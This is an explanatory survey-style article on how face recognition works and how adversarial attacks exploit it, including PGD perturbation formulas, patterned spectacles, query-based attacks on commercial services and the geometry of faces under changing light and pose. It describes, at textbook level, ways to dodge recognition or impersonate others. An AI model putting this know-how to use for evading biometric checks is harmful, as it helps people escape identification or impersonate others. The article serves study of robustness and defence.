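# Adversarial robustness of face recognition under changing light and head pose

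## Face recognition, adversarial attacks, and why faces are a hard case

Face recognition is the automatic comparison of face images, either to confirm that a person is who they claim to be or to find out who they are. Phones use it to unlock, banks to open accounts remotely, airports to check travellers against their documents, and police forces to search collections of photographs. An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to a face recognition system's input, intended to cause an error. The attacker may edit the digital image, wear a printed object or shine light on a face. Adversarial robustness is the degree to which a system keeps giving correct answers under such attacks.

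Faces also look very different from one picture to the next, even without an attack. In *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition*, Kim, Jain and Liu (2025) quote a 1966 remark by Bledsoe, Chan and Bisson, who were among the first to work on the problem, about the "great variability in head rotation and tilt, lighting intensity and angle". This variability can either help or spoil an attack.

### From photograph to score

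A face recognition system first enrols a known person by taking a picture and storing a compact numerical summary of it. Later it takes a new picture, called the probe, computes the same kind of summary and compares the two summaries.

Both pictures being compared go through the same steps. A detector finds the face in the camera image and marks five landmarks on the eyes, nose and mouth. Alignment shifts, rotates and scales the picture so that the landmarks fall as close as possible to fixed positions, then crops it to a small square. A neural network turns the square into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the face. *Frankenstein in the Pipeline* (2026) gives typical sizes for these stages. A surveillance scene has about two million pixel values, the aligned crop has 12,544 pixels (112 by 112), and the embedding has 512 numbers. Comparing the two embeddings produces one similarity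 score.

*A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks and defense strategies* (Kilany and Mahfouz, 2025) reports that alignment raised the ordinary accuracy of FaceNet, an influential early network, from 98.87% to 99.63%. But alignment only shifts, rotates and scales a flat picture, so it can correct only a sideways tilt of the head and differences in size and position. When the head turns away from the camera, parts of the face, such as a cheek, are hidden, and alignment can't restore them. It can't remove shadows either. The network has to recognize the face despite these remaining differences.

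It learns to do so from a large set of labelled photographs. Training pulls the embeddings of one person's pictures together and pushes those of different people apart. Most recent systems compare embeddings by the cosine of the angle between them. If f(a) is the embedding of image a, the score for images a and b is

s(a, b) = f(a) · f(b) / (‖f(a)‖ ‖f(b)‖).

A score of 1 means the two embeddings point in the same direction, and a score of 0 means they are perpendicular. The system declares a match when the score exceeds its similarity threshold, written τ below.

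The same similarity score can mean different things in different networks, so it is hard to interpret without knowing how the network scores strangers. In *AI Evasion and Impersonation Attacks on Facial Re-Identification with Activation Map Explanations* (2026), attackers tried to impersonate specific people. Before the attackers changed anything, their similarity to those people was 66% under one network, ResNet50, and 18% under another, FaceNet.

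### Verification, search and the threshold

One-to-one verification compares a probe with a single enrolled image of the person the user claims to be. One-to-many search, also called identification, compares the probe with a gallery of enrolled images. Sometimes the operator knows that the person is in the gallery and only wants the most likely candidates, ranked. A watchlist search is harder because most people who walk past the camera are not on the list, and the system must return no match for them.

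A face recognition system makes a false match when it takes two people for one, and a false non-match when it fails to connect two pictures of the same person. The false match rate (FMR) is the share of comparisons between different people that the system wrongly accepts. Raising the threshold drives the FMR towards zero and the false non-match rate towards one, according to work on demographic differences by NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. No threshold is correct in itself, and the system's owner picks one to carry out a policy, according to a NIST training slide.

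Large galleries make the choice severe. Most search algorithms work by comparing the probe with each of the N enrolled people in turn. If the comparisons are independent, the chance that a search for someone who is not enrolled returns at least one wrong person is, in the model that NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* describes,

1 − (1 − FMR)ᴺ.

With a false match rate of one in a million and a gallery of one million people, the expected number of false matches per search is 1,000,000 × 0.000001 = 1. The chance of at least one false match is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. The expected number is higher than 0.63 because some searches return two or more wrong people. Reducing the chance to about 1% would require a false match rate near one in a hundred million.

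Real galleries violate the independence assumption. NIST notes that false match rates depend on the age, sex and origin of the two people compared, so a given person's risk of a false match depends on who else is enrolled. A significant minority of search algorithms also do not follow the formula, and some of these adjust their scores to keep the false alarm rate constant as the gallery grows.

The threshold also depends on the whole processing chain, so a threshold set for one chain can give the wrong error rate on another. In *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold*, Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın (2026) examined thresholds that researchers on adversarial photo protection had copied from paper to paper since 2021. The thresholds were supposed to give a false match rate of 1%. They came close on aligned crops, but the rate rose to between 2.3% and 5.4% on whole photographs, which many of the same papers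 fed to the networks.

### How an attack moves the score

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed, often slightly, to make a model give a wrong answer. In face recognition, the attacker aims either to dodge or to impersonate. Dodging means not being recognised as oneself, so the score between the attacker's probe and the attacker's own enrolled image must fall below the threshold τ. A person on a watchlist has a reason to dodge, and so does someone applying for a second passport under another name. Impersonation means being recognised as a chosen other person, so the score against that person's image must rise above τ.

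The score margin is the distance between a score and the threshold, τ. Suppose, using invented figures, that τ is 0.30 and an attacker's unaltered face scores 0.70 against their own enrolled picture. To dodge recognition, the attacker must overcome a margin of 0.40. If the same attacker scores 0.05 against a stranger, the margin for impersonating that stranger is 0.25. Raising the threshold widens the margin for impersonation but narrows it for dodging, so a strict threshold is not a general defence.

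For a digital attack, researchers usually limit how much the image may change. Write x for the original image and δ for the perturbation, the list of changes to its pixels. A norm-bounded attack uses

x′ = x + δ, with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

The norm ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any single pixel value, so the condition limits each change to at most ε. A common choice is ε = 8/255, about 3% of the range from black to white, and people rarely notice changes that small.

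Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard way to find a good δ within the limit. The attacker asks how the score would respond to a tiny change in each pixel value, takes a small step in the helpful direction, pulls any value that has gone too far back inside the limit, and repeats. To impersonate the person in image t, the step is

δₖ₊₁ = Π( δₖ + α · sign ∇s(x + δₖ, t) ),

where ∇s is the gradient of the score with respect to the pixels, α is the step size, and Π cuts each entry of δ back to between −ε and ε and keeps the image within valid brightness values. The sign function keeps only the direction of each change, so every pixel value moves by the same amount. For dodging, t becomes an enrolled image of the attacker, and a minus sign in front of α turns the climb into a descent. If that enrolled image happens to be x itself, the attacker has to start from a small random δ. An image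 compared with itself already has the highest possible score, and at a maximum the gradient is zero.

A worn object calls for a different constraint. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems*, write the altered image as

x′ = (1 − M) · x + M · p,

where the mask M equals 1 on the area of the object and 0 elsewhere, and p is the pattern on it. Inside the mask the attacker may choose bold colours, since a pair of patterned spectacles need not be invisible. Outside it nothing changes.

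PGD needs the network's gradient, which an attacker can compute directly only with access to the model's internals (a white-box attack). A black-box attacker lacks that access and usually either sends images to the target and learns from its outputs, or builds or downloads a substitute network, attacks that, and hopes the result transfers. *FaceSec*, by Tong, Chen and colleagues, divides the attacker's knowledge further, into the training data and the architecture (the layout of the network), and tests how much each helps. Knowing the architecture helped a black-box attacker significantly more than knowing the training data. This is a concern for any system built on a published architecture, even if its owner guards the training photographs closely.

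In an adaptive attack, the attacker takes the defence into account. Suppose a system blurs each image before it computes the embedding. A perturbation made of fine speckle may vanish in the blur, making the defence look strong. An adaptive attacker includes the blur in the gradient calculation and looks for a coarser pattern that survives it. Tong and colleagues observe that many defences against digital attacks on faces have failed against adaptive attacks.

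Alignment can weaken an attack, although nobody designed it as a defence. Parlayıcı and colleagues tested photographs that carried a dodging perturbation. When they resized the whole picture to fit the network, as most work in that field does, a standard transfer attack succeeded for 54.8% of the images. When the same files went through detection, alignment and cropping, its success rate fell by 30.5 percentage points. An attack that distributed its changes differently lost only 6.9 points from 92.9%. Most of the loss came from resampling, because alignment reads the pixels on a different grid, which blurs a fine pattern tuned to the original one. When the researchers included alignment in the optimisation, success on networks unknown to the attacker and on a commercial system rose by 24 to 58 points, so the earlier drop was mostly due to the attack ignoring alignment rather than to the system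 being robust.

### What makes faces demanding

An ordinary image classifier is usually tested on the same categories it was trained on, such as cats and lorries. Face recognition is usually open-set, so the network must correctly compare people who did not appear in its training data, and its developers cannot train it on attacks against the people it will eventually protect. Tong and colleagues studied five publicly available systems and found the open-set ones more vulnerable than the closed-set ones, whose training data include every identity they must recognise. However, they tested verification in the open-set case and identification in the closed-set case, so some of the difference may come from the task.

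All faces have the same basic layout, and some look nearly identical. Identical twins are the clearest example, and Kim, Jain and Liu also include relatives and unrelated look-alikes. One person's region of embedding space may lie close to another's, so an impersonator who is free to choose a victim can start with someone whose region is close to their own.

This crowding pushes thresholds up, as does the greater chance of a false match in a large gallery. Kim, Paik and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking High Confidence*, note that NIST's verification tests report results at a false match rate of one in a million, and that Amazon advises police users of its recognition service to require a confidence score of at least 99 out of 100. Requirements for logging in are looser but have also become stricter. According to Biometric Update, a trade publication, a revision of NIST's guidance lowered the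 permitted false match rate from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000.

Such rates describe strangers who make no effort to get in. An attacker can try repeatedly, and the search formula also applies to repeated attempts. At a rate of one in 10,000, if a hundred different strangers each try once, there is about a 1% chance that at least one succeeds, assuming the attempts are independent. A skilled attacker's attempts are not independent, because each result can guide the next attempt. Kim, Paik and colleagues showed that at most 100 returned scores per target were often enough to defeat even the strict settings of a commercial service. Their attack needed a service that reveals its scores, and a system that only accepts or rejects a face gives an attacker less information.

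In face recognition, attackers also control the object that the system measures. They decide what to put on their faces, which way to look and often where to stand. However, a physical attack is harder to carry out reliably than a digital one. A perturbation in an image file reaches the network more or less unchanged, whereas a printed pattern can be distorted by the printer's limited range of colours, the light in the room, the lens, the sensor, the alignment step and the movement of the head.

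Tong and colleagues treat simulated stickers and masks as a pessimistic test because the simulation puts fewer constraints on the attacker than the real world does. A system that resists the simulated pattern should therefore resist the printed one. However, an attack that succeeds in simulation may fail when it is printed and worn.

### Light and head pose

Moses, Adini and Ullman (1994), in *Face Recognition*, found that changes in light and viewpoint altered a face image by amounts that were "almost always larger" than the change from one person to another. In their fuller account of the work, also in *Face Recognition*, Adini, Moses and Ullman (1997) describe photographing 25 men without beards or glasses, with lamp, camera and expression controlled separately. They counted a face as missed if two pictures of the same man under different conditions differed more than pictures of him and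 another man under the same conditions.

In one study, a system that compared raw brightness values missed all 25 faces when the lamp moved from the left to the right, and all 25 when the view turned by 34 degrees. A smile caused no misses. The study also tested 107 image operators, including edge detectors and filters that many researchers had thought insensitive to light. Most still missed over half the faces when the lamp moved from left to right. The best ones, which respond to horizontal features such as the eyes and mouth, missed five of the 25. Every operator missed more than half the faces after the 34-degree turn. When the lamp moved only from the left to the centre, or the view turned by 17 degrees, the best operators missed 8%. People who had learned the same faces recognised them in new pictures more than 97% of the time.

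The sample is small and all male, and the operators were not specific to faces. A modern network learns from many photographs to discount this variation, so the result does not carry over to embeddings, but it does show how much variation the network has to discount. *Illumination Cones for Recognition Under Variable Lighting* used faces as test objects because of the same observation. The illumination cone is the set of all images that one object in a fixed pose can produce under any lighting.

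Light and pose enter the study of attacks in three separate ways, and a single experiment can easily mix them up.

Changes in light and head pose lower the score margin even with no attacker present. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the threshold is 0.30 and that a frontal picture in even light scores 0.70 against the enrolled image, a margin of 0.40. The same person, turned and lit from the side, scores 0.38, which leaves a margin of 0.08. The system matches the person correctly both times, but an attack that lowers the score by 0.10 would fail on the frontal picture and succeed on the turned one. The system's owner could restore some margin by lowering the threshold to 0.20, but the system would then admit an impostor who scores 0.25. Scores drop in a similar way in real use whenever a camera is mounted too high or too low for the person in front of it. NIST notes that the up-and-down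 angle of the face affects most algorithms.

Light and pose also disturb an attack made by other means. A pattern on a pair of spectacles narrows as the head turns, and a warm lamp shifts its colours. Attackers prepare for this by optimising the average score over many simulated views instead of the score in one:

maximise over p: E[ s(v(x, p), t) ].

Here v(x, p) is the face x wearing the pattern p under a randomly drawn pose, light and print error, and E is the average over the draws. A pattern found this way is usually less effective in any one view but works in more of them. These variations also make experiments harder to interpret. If an attack stops working when the wearer turns, the recogniser has not necessarily become harder to fool, since the turn may have both spoiled the pattern and reduced the margin by which the recogniser identifies the wearer. To separate the two effects,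 an experimenter has to photograph the same person in the same pose without the pattern.

Attackers can also use light and pose to fool a face recognition system. Wang and colleagues list infrared light, projected patterns and visible illumination among the media that attackers have used, and someone with no equipment can choose which lamp to stand beside and how to angle their head. The pixel limit ε is of little use here, because moving a lamp from one side of a face to the other changes large areas of the image by far more than 8/255. The change is visible, but the result is still an ordinary photograph of a face. A network that resists every perturbation within the limit may still fail on it.

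## The geometry of face images under changing light and pose

Moving a lamp changes most of the pixels in a face image, but only in certain combinations. Two neighbouring patches of a cheek point in almost the same direction, so they brighten and darken together as the lamp moves. In the 1990s and early 2000s, computer vision researchers worked out how tightly the shape of a face constrains its pixel values. They treated an image with n pixels as a point in n-dimensional space, with one dimension for the brightness of each pixel, and asked what region of that space the images of a single face occupy. Changes in lighting keep the image within this region, while an attacker who edits the image file can also move it outside.

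### The Lambertian image

The simplest model of skin is a Lambertian surface, an ideal matte surface whose brightness depends on the angle of the light but not on the viewpoint. Take the small patch of skin that one pixel sees. Its normal u is an arrow of length one pointing straight out of the skin, and its albedo ρ is the share of incoming light that it reflects. The lamp is so far away that its light reaches every part of the face from the same direction. An arrow s points towards the lamp, and the length of s is the lamp's strength. The brightness of the patch is then

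ρ u · s = ρ ‖s‖ cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the normal and the direction of the lamp. A patch that faces the lamp directly is brightest, and a patch seen edge-on from the lamp is black. For a patch that faces away, the formula gives a negative number. Such a patch is simply in shadow, so its brightness is zero. Write b = ρu for each pixel, which is a row of three numbers, and stack the rows into a matrix B. The whole image is

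x = max(Bs, 0),

where the maximum replaces every negative entry with zero.

This formula covers attached shadows, which lie on patches that face away from the lamp. It leaves out cast shadows, such as the nose's shadow on a cheek, so it is exact only for convex objects, because no part of a convex object can shade another.

If the lamp reaches every visible patch, the maximum has no effect and x = Bs, a sum of the three columns of B weighted by s₁, s₂ and s₃. Each column has one entry per pixel, so it can be treated as an image. Every shadow-free picture of the face in this pose is therefore a weighted sum of the same three basis images. The set of all such sums is a linear subspace, a flat set through the origin of image space. It has three dimensions, however many pixels the camera has, because three numbers describe the lamp.

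The image of a face under two lamps is the sum of its images under each lamp alone, and changing a lamp's brightness multiplies its image by a positive number. Any sum of possible images with nonnegative weights is therefore also a possible image of the face, so the set of possible images is a convex cone. Without shadows, a second lamp produces no new images, since Bs₁ + Bs₂ = B(s₁ + s₂), which is the image under one lamp at s₁ + s₂. Shadows break this equality because the negative entries for each lamp become zero before the addition.

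A toy object with three white facets, each filling one pixel, shows the effect. Its rows are

b₁ = (0, 0, 1), b₂ = (0.6, 0, 0.8), b₃ = (−0.6, 0, 0.8).

The first facet faces the camera, the second tilts to the right and the third to the left. A lamp at the camera, s = (0, 0, 1), gives the image (1, 0.8, 0.8). A lamp on the right, s = (1, 0, 0), gives Bs = (0, 0.6, −0.6), so the third facet is in shadow and the image is (0, 0.6, 0). With both lamps on, the image is (1, 1.4, 0.8). One lamp at the combined position (1, 0, 1) gives (1, 1.4, 0.2). These two images differ only in the third pixel, because moving a single lamp to the right reduces the light on the third facet, while adding a second lamp can only increase it.

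All shadow-free images of this object satisfy x₂ + x₃ = 1.6 x₁. They span only two dimensions because the object's three normals lie in one plane; the normals of a face vary enough to span three. The single-lamp image meets the condition, since 1.4 + 0.2 = 1.6. The two-lamp image does not, since 1.4 + 0.8 = 2.2, so it lies outside the span of B. Its distance from that span is 0.28, about 15% of the image's length of 1.90.

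The full cone of this object consists of all images without negative entries for which x₂ + x₃ is at least 1.6 x₁. No arrangement of distant lamps can therefore make the middle facet bright while both side facets stay dark. Even raising the middle pixel, x₁, of (1, 0.8, 0.8) by 0.03, roughly the 8/255 often allowed in digital attacks, gives an image that no distant lighting of the object could produce.

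### Theorems about the cone

Belhumeur and Kriegman (1998) showed in *What Is the Set of Images of an Object* that the set of images of any object in a fixed pose under changing light is a convex cone, whatever the object's shape and material. They call this result trivial in some sense because it relies only on the fact that light adds up.

They also proved that, for a convex Lambertian object, the cone has flat sides and finitely many edges, called extreme rays. Each extreme ray is the image under a light that just grazes two patches because its direction, bᵢ × bⱼ, is perpendicular to both their normals. Every other image in the cone is a sum of extreme rays with non-negative weights. An object with m distinct normals has at most m(m − 1) extreme rays, so a thousand normals can give almost a million.

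The shadow-free subspace determines the whole cone, including the heavily shadowed images. Three shadow-free pictures under three different lamps are enough to build the cone, even if the lamp positions are unknown. In that case, the pictures determine B only up to an invertible 3 × 3 matrix A, because Bs = (BA)(A⁻¹s), but B and BA have the same span, and the construction uses only the span. Some rounder objects need as many as five pictures, because any lamp away from the camera leaves part of the surface in shadow.

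The dimension of the cone equals the number of distinct normals. The toy object has three, so its cone has three dimensions, even though its shadow-free images fill only two. On a ball, each pixel has a different normal, so the cone has as many dimensions as the image has pixels. Dimension counts the directions in which a cone extends, not how far it extends in each. A cone can extend in every direction and still be thin in some of them, as a sheet of paper is, so a high dimension does not necessarily mean that cones overlap enough to make recognition difficult.

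Belhumeur and Kriegman conjectured that most of a cone's volume lies close to a low-dimensional subspace. They had no proof, so they computed extreme rays for two real objects, the corner of a cardboard box and a tennis ball, and measured how much the rays spread in each direction. For the box, which shows three faces, the spread dropped sharply after the third direction. For both objects, it fell by a factor of at least 100 within the first fifteen directions.

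They also proved that if two objects have the same shape but different albedo, their cones differ only by a fixed factor for each pixel. In this model, a lamp changes where the image lies within the wearer's cone, while face paint changes the albedo and so stretches the whole cone.

### Why nine dimensions are nearly enough

A mathematical reason for the flatness came from Basri and Jacobs, whose argument Lee, Ho and Kriegman (2001), in *Nine Points of Light*, summarise. A matte patch collects light from the entire half-sphere of directions in front of it, and gives light arriving at angle θ the weight

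k(θ) = max(cos θ, 0).

The brightness of each point on a matte face depends on an average of light from such a broad range of directions that fine detail in the lighting hardly affects it. If someone replaces one distant lamp with two weaker ones close together, the face looks almost the same.

Spherical harmonics make the argument precise. They are patterns on the surface of a sphere, analogous to sine waves on a circle, and a weighted sum of them can describe any ordinary distribution of light around a face. The single harmonic of order 0 is constant. The three of order 1 are proportional to the coordinates x, y and z, and the five of order 2 come from products of coordinates, such as xy and xz. Higher orders vary more finely. The more of the weight function k an order makes up, the more strongly it can affect the image. Squaring k and integrating over the sphere gives a total energy of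 2π/3, which divides among the orders as follows.

| Order | Harmonics | Energy | Share of total | Cumulative share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | π/4 | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| 1 | 3 | π/3 | 50.0% | 87.5% |
| 2 | 5 | 5π/64 | 11.7% | 99.2% |

Odd orders above 1 contribute nothing, and even orders from 4 upwards account for the remaining 0.8%. Nine basis images, one for each harmonic up to order 2, can therefore closely approximate every image of a convex matte object in a fixed pose. The three harmonics of order 1 give the columns of B, which span the shadow-free subspace. The other six capture most of the effect of attached shadows.

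The 99.2% accuracy is for a surface whose patches face all directions equally, such as a complete ball. A photograph shows only the half of the directions that face the camera, and dark skin or eyebrows count for less than bright skin, so the accuracy for a given face can be higher or lower. Frolova, Simakov and Basri derived lower bounds on the accuracy for objects of any shape and albedo, and also examined lamps close to the object.

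In earlier experiments, researchers moved a lamp around a real face and found that five dimensions, rather than nine, accounted for most of the variation in the pictures. Ramamoorthi, in *Analytic PCA Construction for Theoretical Analysis of Lighting Variability*, traced the difference to the single viewpoint. One view shows only half of the possible surface directions. Over that half, the nine harmonics are no longer independent, and recombining them concentrates the variation in fewer images. His calculation for a face predicts that three dimensions capture 91% of the variance and five capture 97%. These figures are close to the 90% and 94% measured earlier, even though the theory ignores the shadow cast by the nose.

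A camera cannot capture the nine harmonic images, because all but the first require negative light from some directions. Lee and colleagues looked for nine lamp positions whose images would serve nearly as well. For each of ten people, they rendered 200 images, each lit by a single lamp, and chose nine of them one at a time. They always took the image with the largest ratio of distance from the subspace of the images already chosen to distance from the harmonic subspace. The chosen lamp positions were similar across people, so they combined them into one arrangement for everybody. With this arrangement, an office that issues driving licences could enrol a person with nine photographs and no 3D model. Lee and colleagues think the cone is thick along the nine-dimensional subspace and thin in the other directions, but they inferred this from good recognition results and did not measure it.

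Changes in light on one face in one pose stay close to a nine-dimensional subspace of the 12,544-dimensional space of aligned crops, leaving the other 12,535 dimensions almost unused. An off-subspace perturbation changes an image in a direction in which none of the training images vary. Lighting produces very little of this kind of change, but an attacker with access to the image file can produce as much as the pixel limit allows.

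Earlier recognition systems used a single subspace for everybody. Eigenfaces, by Turk and Pentland, pools everyone's training pictures and uses principal component analysis to find the directions in which they vary most. It describes a new picture by its coordinates along perhaps 20 of these directions and gives it the name of the nearest training picture. Lighting causes much of the variation, so the leading directions partly record the light, and dropping the first three usually improves recognition when the light changes. Fisherfaces, by Belhumeur, Hespanha and Kriegman, also uses the names of the people in the training pictures. It chooses directions in which pictures of different people lie far apart compared with pictures of the same person, so a direction that mostly records lighting ranks low. Neither method has a physical model to predict how a known face would look under lighting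 absent from the training pictures.

### Pose as a family of cones

Each pixel shows the same patch of skin when only the light changes, but a different patch when the head turns, so a single matrix B no longer describes all the images. Averaging a frontal image with a turned one gives a double exposure with two noses rather than an image of a half-turned head. The images of a face across poses therefore do not form a convex cone. With fixed light, they form a curved set of at most six dimensions, three for the head's position and three for its rotation.

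In *From Few to Many*, Georghiades, Belhumeur and Kriegman found no simple structure for pose like the one for light, so they gave each person a separate cone for each of many viewpoints. They built the cones from the 3D shape of the face, which they recovered from seven photographs. The person faced the camera while a lamp moved to unknown positions within 12 degrees of the camera's axis. An algorithm estimated B from the photographs, leaving out pixels that were in shadow or too bright for the sensor. It then adjusted the normals to form one continuous surface, and repeated both steps ten to fifteen times.

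Shading alone does not determine a surface's depth or its tilt in two directions. Georghiades and colleagues determined these using general knowledge about faces: the left and right halves should be symmetrical, the forehead and chin should be about equally far forward, and the depth of the face should be about twice the distance between the eyes.

Using this surface, they rendered the face under many lamps, tracing the path of the light to find the cast shadows. They then warped these frontal images to other viewpoints, moving each pixel to where its patch of skin would appear on the turned head. They sampled 13 elevations and 9 sideways angles in 4-degree steps, which gave 117 viewpoints, each with its own cone. An 11-dimensional subspace captured over 99% of the variation in each cone's rendered images. Basri and Jacobs used only nine dimensions, but their nine harmonics do not cover cast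 shadows, which these images contained. To save computing time, they then combined each person's 117 subspaces into one 100-dimensional subspace.

Recognition works by distance. If the columns of Q are perpendicular basis images of length one for a subspace, the distance from a picture x to it is

d(x) = ‖x − QQᵀx‖,

the length of what remains after the best reconstruction of x from the basis. A nearest-subspace classifier gives the picture the identity whose subspace lies closest. The ranking stays the same under an edit perpendicular to all the enrolled subspaces, because such an edit adds the same amount to every squared distance.

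### The test on the Yale Face Database B

To test the method, Georghiades and colleagues built a dome with 64 flash lamps around a chair and photographed ten people in nine poses. One pose was frontal, five were 12 degrees from the camera's axis, and three were 24 degrees from it. The 64 pictures of each pose took about two seconds, so the head and expression hardly changed between them. The test used 45 of the 64 lamps, for a total of 4,050 images. These are part of the Yale Face Database B, which the group made public.

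Each method was trained on the same seven frontal pictures of each person, taken with nearly frontal light. The first experiment kept the pose frontal and moved the lamp. Each column gives the largest angle between the lamp and the camera's axis in one group of test images, and the entries are the percentages of images that were misidentified.

| Method | Lamp up to 25° | Up to 50° | Up to 77° |
|---|---|---|---|
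| Correlation (nearest training picture) | 0.0 | 23.3 | 73.6 |
| Eigenfaces, 20 directions | 0.0 | 25.8 | 75.7 |
| Eigenfaces without the first three | 0.0 | 19.2 | 66.4 |
| 3-dimensional subspace | 0.0 | 0.0 | 15.0 |
| Cone with attached shadows | 0.0 | 0.0 | 8.6 |
| Cone with cast shadows as well | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 11-dimensional approximation of that cone | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Errors fall as the model includes more of the physics. A three-dimensional subspace without shadows handles lamps up to 50 degrees off the axis. At the most extreme angles, adding attached shadows removes almost half of the remaining errors, and adding cast shadows removes the rest. Directly comparing a picture with the stored ones fails for about three in four images at those angles, even though it uses the same seven pictures for training. The flat approximation does as well as the cone, which supports the conjecture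 about flatness for faces.

In the second experiment the pose changed too. These percentages cover all lamp positions.

| Method | Frontal | 12° away | 24° away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 29.1 | 75.8 | 87.2 |
| Frontal cone | 0.0 | 65.3 | 82.0 |
| Correlation, with a search over shifts and sizes | 37.6 | 47.0 | 63.6 |
| Frontal cone, with the same search | 0.7 | 15.5 | 48.1 |
| Cones for 117 viewpoints, with the same search | 0.9 | 2.7 | 5.5 |

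The frontal cone handled changing light without error in the frontal pose, but it misidentified 65.3% of faces at 12 degrees because the images no longer lined up with it. Part of this error came from shifts in the face's position and size, and searching over both reduced the error rate to 15.5%. At 24 degrees, the same search still left an error rate of 48.1%, and only cones for other viewpoints reduced it further. The full method's remaining errors occurred mostly in difficult lighting. Its error rate was 3.41% overall, but under the most extreme lighting it rose to 8.7% across all poses and 12.6% at 24 degrees.

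In the frontal pose, each extension of the cone method raised the error, from 0.0% to 0.7% and then 0.9%. Georghiades and colleagues attribute this to the extra freedom, which gives a picture more ways to match the wrong person. The increase is small with ten people enrolled, but the same mechanism could matter more in a large gallery, where a model that accepts each person in more poses and lights also brings that person's images closer to other people's.

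This experiment varied lamp, pose and person separately, so it can show what caused an error, but it is much weaker evidence of how a deployed system would perform. All the people in the test pictures were enrolled, so the method never had to reject a stranger and needed no threshold. Ten people are also far too few to measure the false match rates in use today. The researchers cropped the images by hand, chose a narrow range of poses and did not include an attacker. The method made no errors under the most extreme frontal lamps, but that result comes from only 140 pictures. If the pictures were independent, the true error rate could still be about 2%, and it could be higher because 14 pictures came from each person.

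### No measurement ignores the light for all objects

The cone method needs several pictures of each person. A system with only one picture would benefit from a measurement that differs between people but doesn't change with the lighting. *In Search of Illumination Invariants*, which Chen, Belhumeur and Jacobs first presented in 2000, proves that no such measurement exists for matte objects in general.

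An illumination invariant is a function that has the same value for all images of an object, whatever the light. It is non-discriminative, and so useless for recognition, if it has the same value for all images of all objects. A theorem shows that for any two smooth images without black pixels, and almost any two distant lamps, there is a smooth matte surface that looks like the first image under the first lamp and like the second image under the second. Both can therefore be images of the same object, so an invariant must have the same value for both. Since this holds for every such pair, any illumination invariant is non-discriminative.

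A special case shows how the construction works. Let I be the image under a lamp directly from the side, (1, 0, 0), and J the image under a lamp at the camera, (0, 0, 1). Write f for the height of the unknown surface and fₓ and f_y for its slopes across and up the picture. The Lambertian formula gives

I = −ρ fₓ / w and J = ρ / w, with w = √(1 + fₓ² + f_y²).

Dividing the first equation by the second removes the albedo and leaves fₓ = −I/J, so the ratio of the two images gives the slope at each pixel. Adding up the slopes along every row gives the surface. With albedo ρ = Jw, this surface reproduces both images, provided the lamps are strong enough to keep the albedo below one. If I and J are photographs of two different people, the result is a painted object that looks like one person in side light and the other in frontal light.

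In this case both images are positive everywhere, so the surface falls all the way from one side of the picture to the other, like a ramp rather than a head. Chen and colleagues point out that whether an invariant exists depends on the set of objects and lights. Their proof covers all matte surfaces, including painted ramps, whereas human faces are a narrow class with similar shapes and limited patterns of colour. For two given photographs of different people, there may be no face-like surface that produces both. The theorem therefore leaves open whether an invariant exists for faces and whether they can be recognised from one picture in any light.

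A face recognition network that gives a person similar scores in different light must rely on regularities of faces, because no function of the image can do this for every matte object. Those regularities need not hold for a printed pattern or painted surface that an attacker adds to the scene.

Chen and colleagues proposed using the direction in which brightness rises fastest at each pixel as a substitute for an invariant. Light affects this direction less than it affects the brightness itself. They measured how much the direction varies in 1,280 pictures of 20 everyday objects under 64 lamps, and used the result to compare faces from the Yale database. With one stored picture per person, the method missed 1.4% of the frontal images under the most extreme lamps, while correlation missed 65.0% of them. *Surface Dependent Representations for Illumination Insensitive Image Comparison* (Osadchy,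 Jacobs and Lindenbaum, 2007) later showed that the best way to compare images depends on the surface. Comparing the directions of brightness change works well where the properties of the material change rapidly in one direction.

### Flattened faces and other departures from the model

Even a complete set of pictures under all possible lamps leaves part of a face's shape unknown. Belhumeur, Kriegman and Yuille, in *The Bas-Relief Ambiguity*, compare the problem to a bas-relief, a shallow carving that seems to have full depth from the front. The ambiguity applies to a surface f and all surfaces of the form

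λ f(x, y) + μx + νy, with λ > 0,

where λ stretches or flattens the surface and μ and ν tilt it. If the albedo changes to match, the original and the altered surface have exactly the same illumination cone, with their shadows included. Small movements of the viewer's head do not reveal the difference. Kriegman and Belhumeur showed that, for a distant viewer, these are the only transformations that leave all the shadows unchanged.

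This is why Georghiades and colleagues had to use facial symmetry and typical facial depth before they could turn the head in their model. It also limits what we can learn about an object from camera images. Within the matte model, a shallow relief with suitable colouring could reproduce every frontal image of a real face, whatever lamps the operator used. A larger turn of the head would reveal the relief, because its flattened features would shift too little.

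Real faces also depart from the matte model. Cast shadows depend on the shape of the whole face, not only on the direction of each patch, so the argument from spherical harmonics does not cover them, and a cone model has to compute them separately. Oily or wet skin has shiny spots, which move when either the lamp or the viewpoint moves. Skin is nearly matte when light strikes it head-on, but much less so at grazing angles, where the full method made most of its errors. The images of a shiny face still form a convex cone, because the contributions of separate lights still add, but three pictures no longer determine that cone. Belhumeur and Kriegman note that finding an unknown material's reflectance exactly could take infinitely many images.

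Saturation can move an image outside the cone. A sensor records any brightness above its maximum as the maximum, so when pixels saturate, the picture under two lamps is no longer the sum of the pictures under each lamp. The three-facet object under a lamp at (4/3, 0, 1) should give (1, 1.6, 0), but a sensor with a maximum of 1 records (1, 1, 0). This violates the condition that x₂ + x₃ is at least 1.6 x₁, so no distant lighting could produce the recorded image without saturation. An ordinary overexposed photograph can therefore lie outside the cone, so being outside it is not by itself evidence of an attack.

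A change of expression, such as raising a cheek or opening the mouth, turns the normals of many patches of the face, which gives a new matrix B and a new cone. Covering expressions in the same way as viewpoints would need another set of cones for each expression. Georghiades and colleagues did not try to handle expression, ageing, beards or glasses. Glasses, which attackers also use to carry patterns, put a new surface in front of the face that is missing from a model built from seven pictures of the bare face.

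## Proofs about networks trained on low-dimensional data

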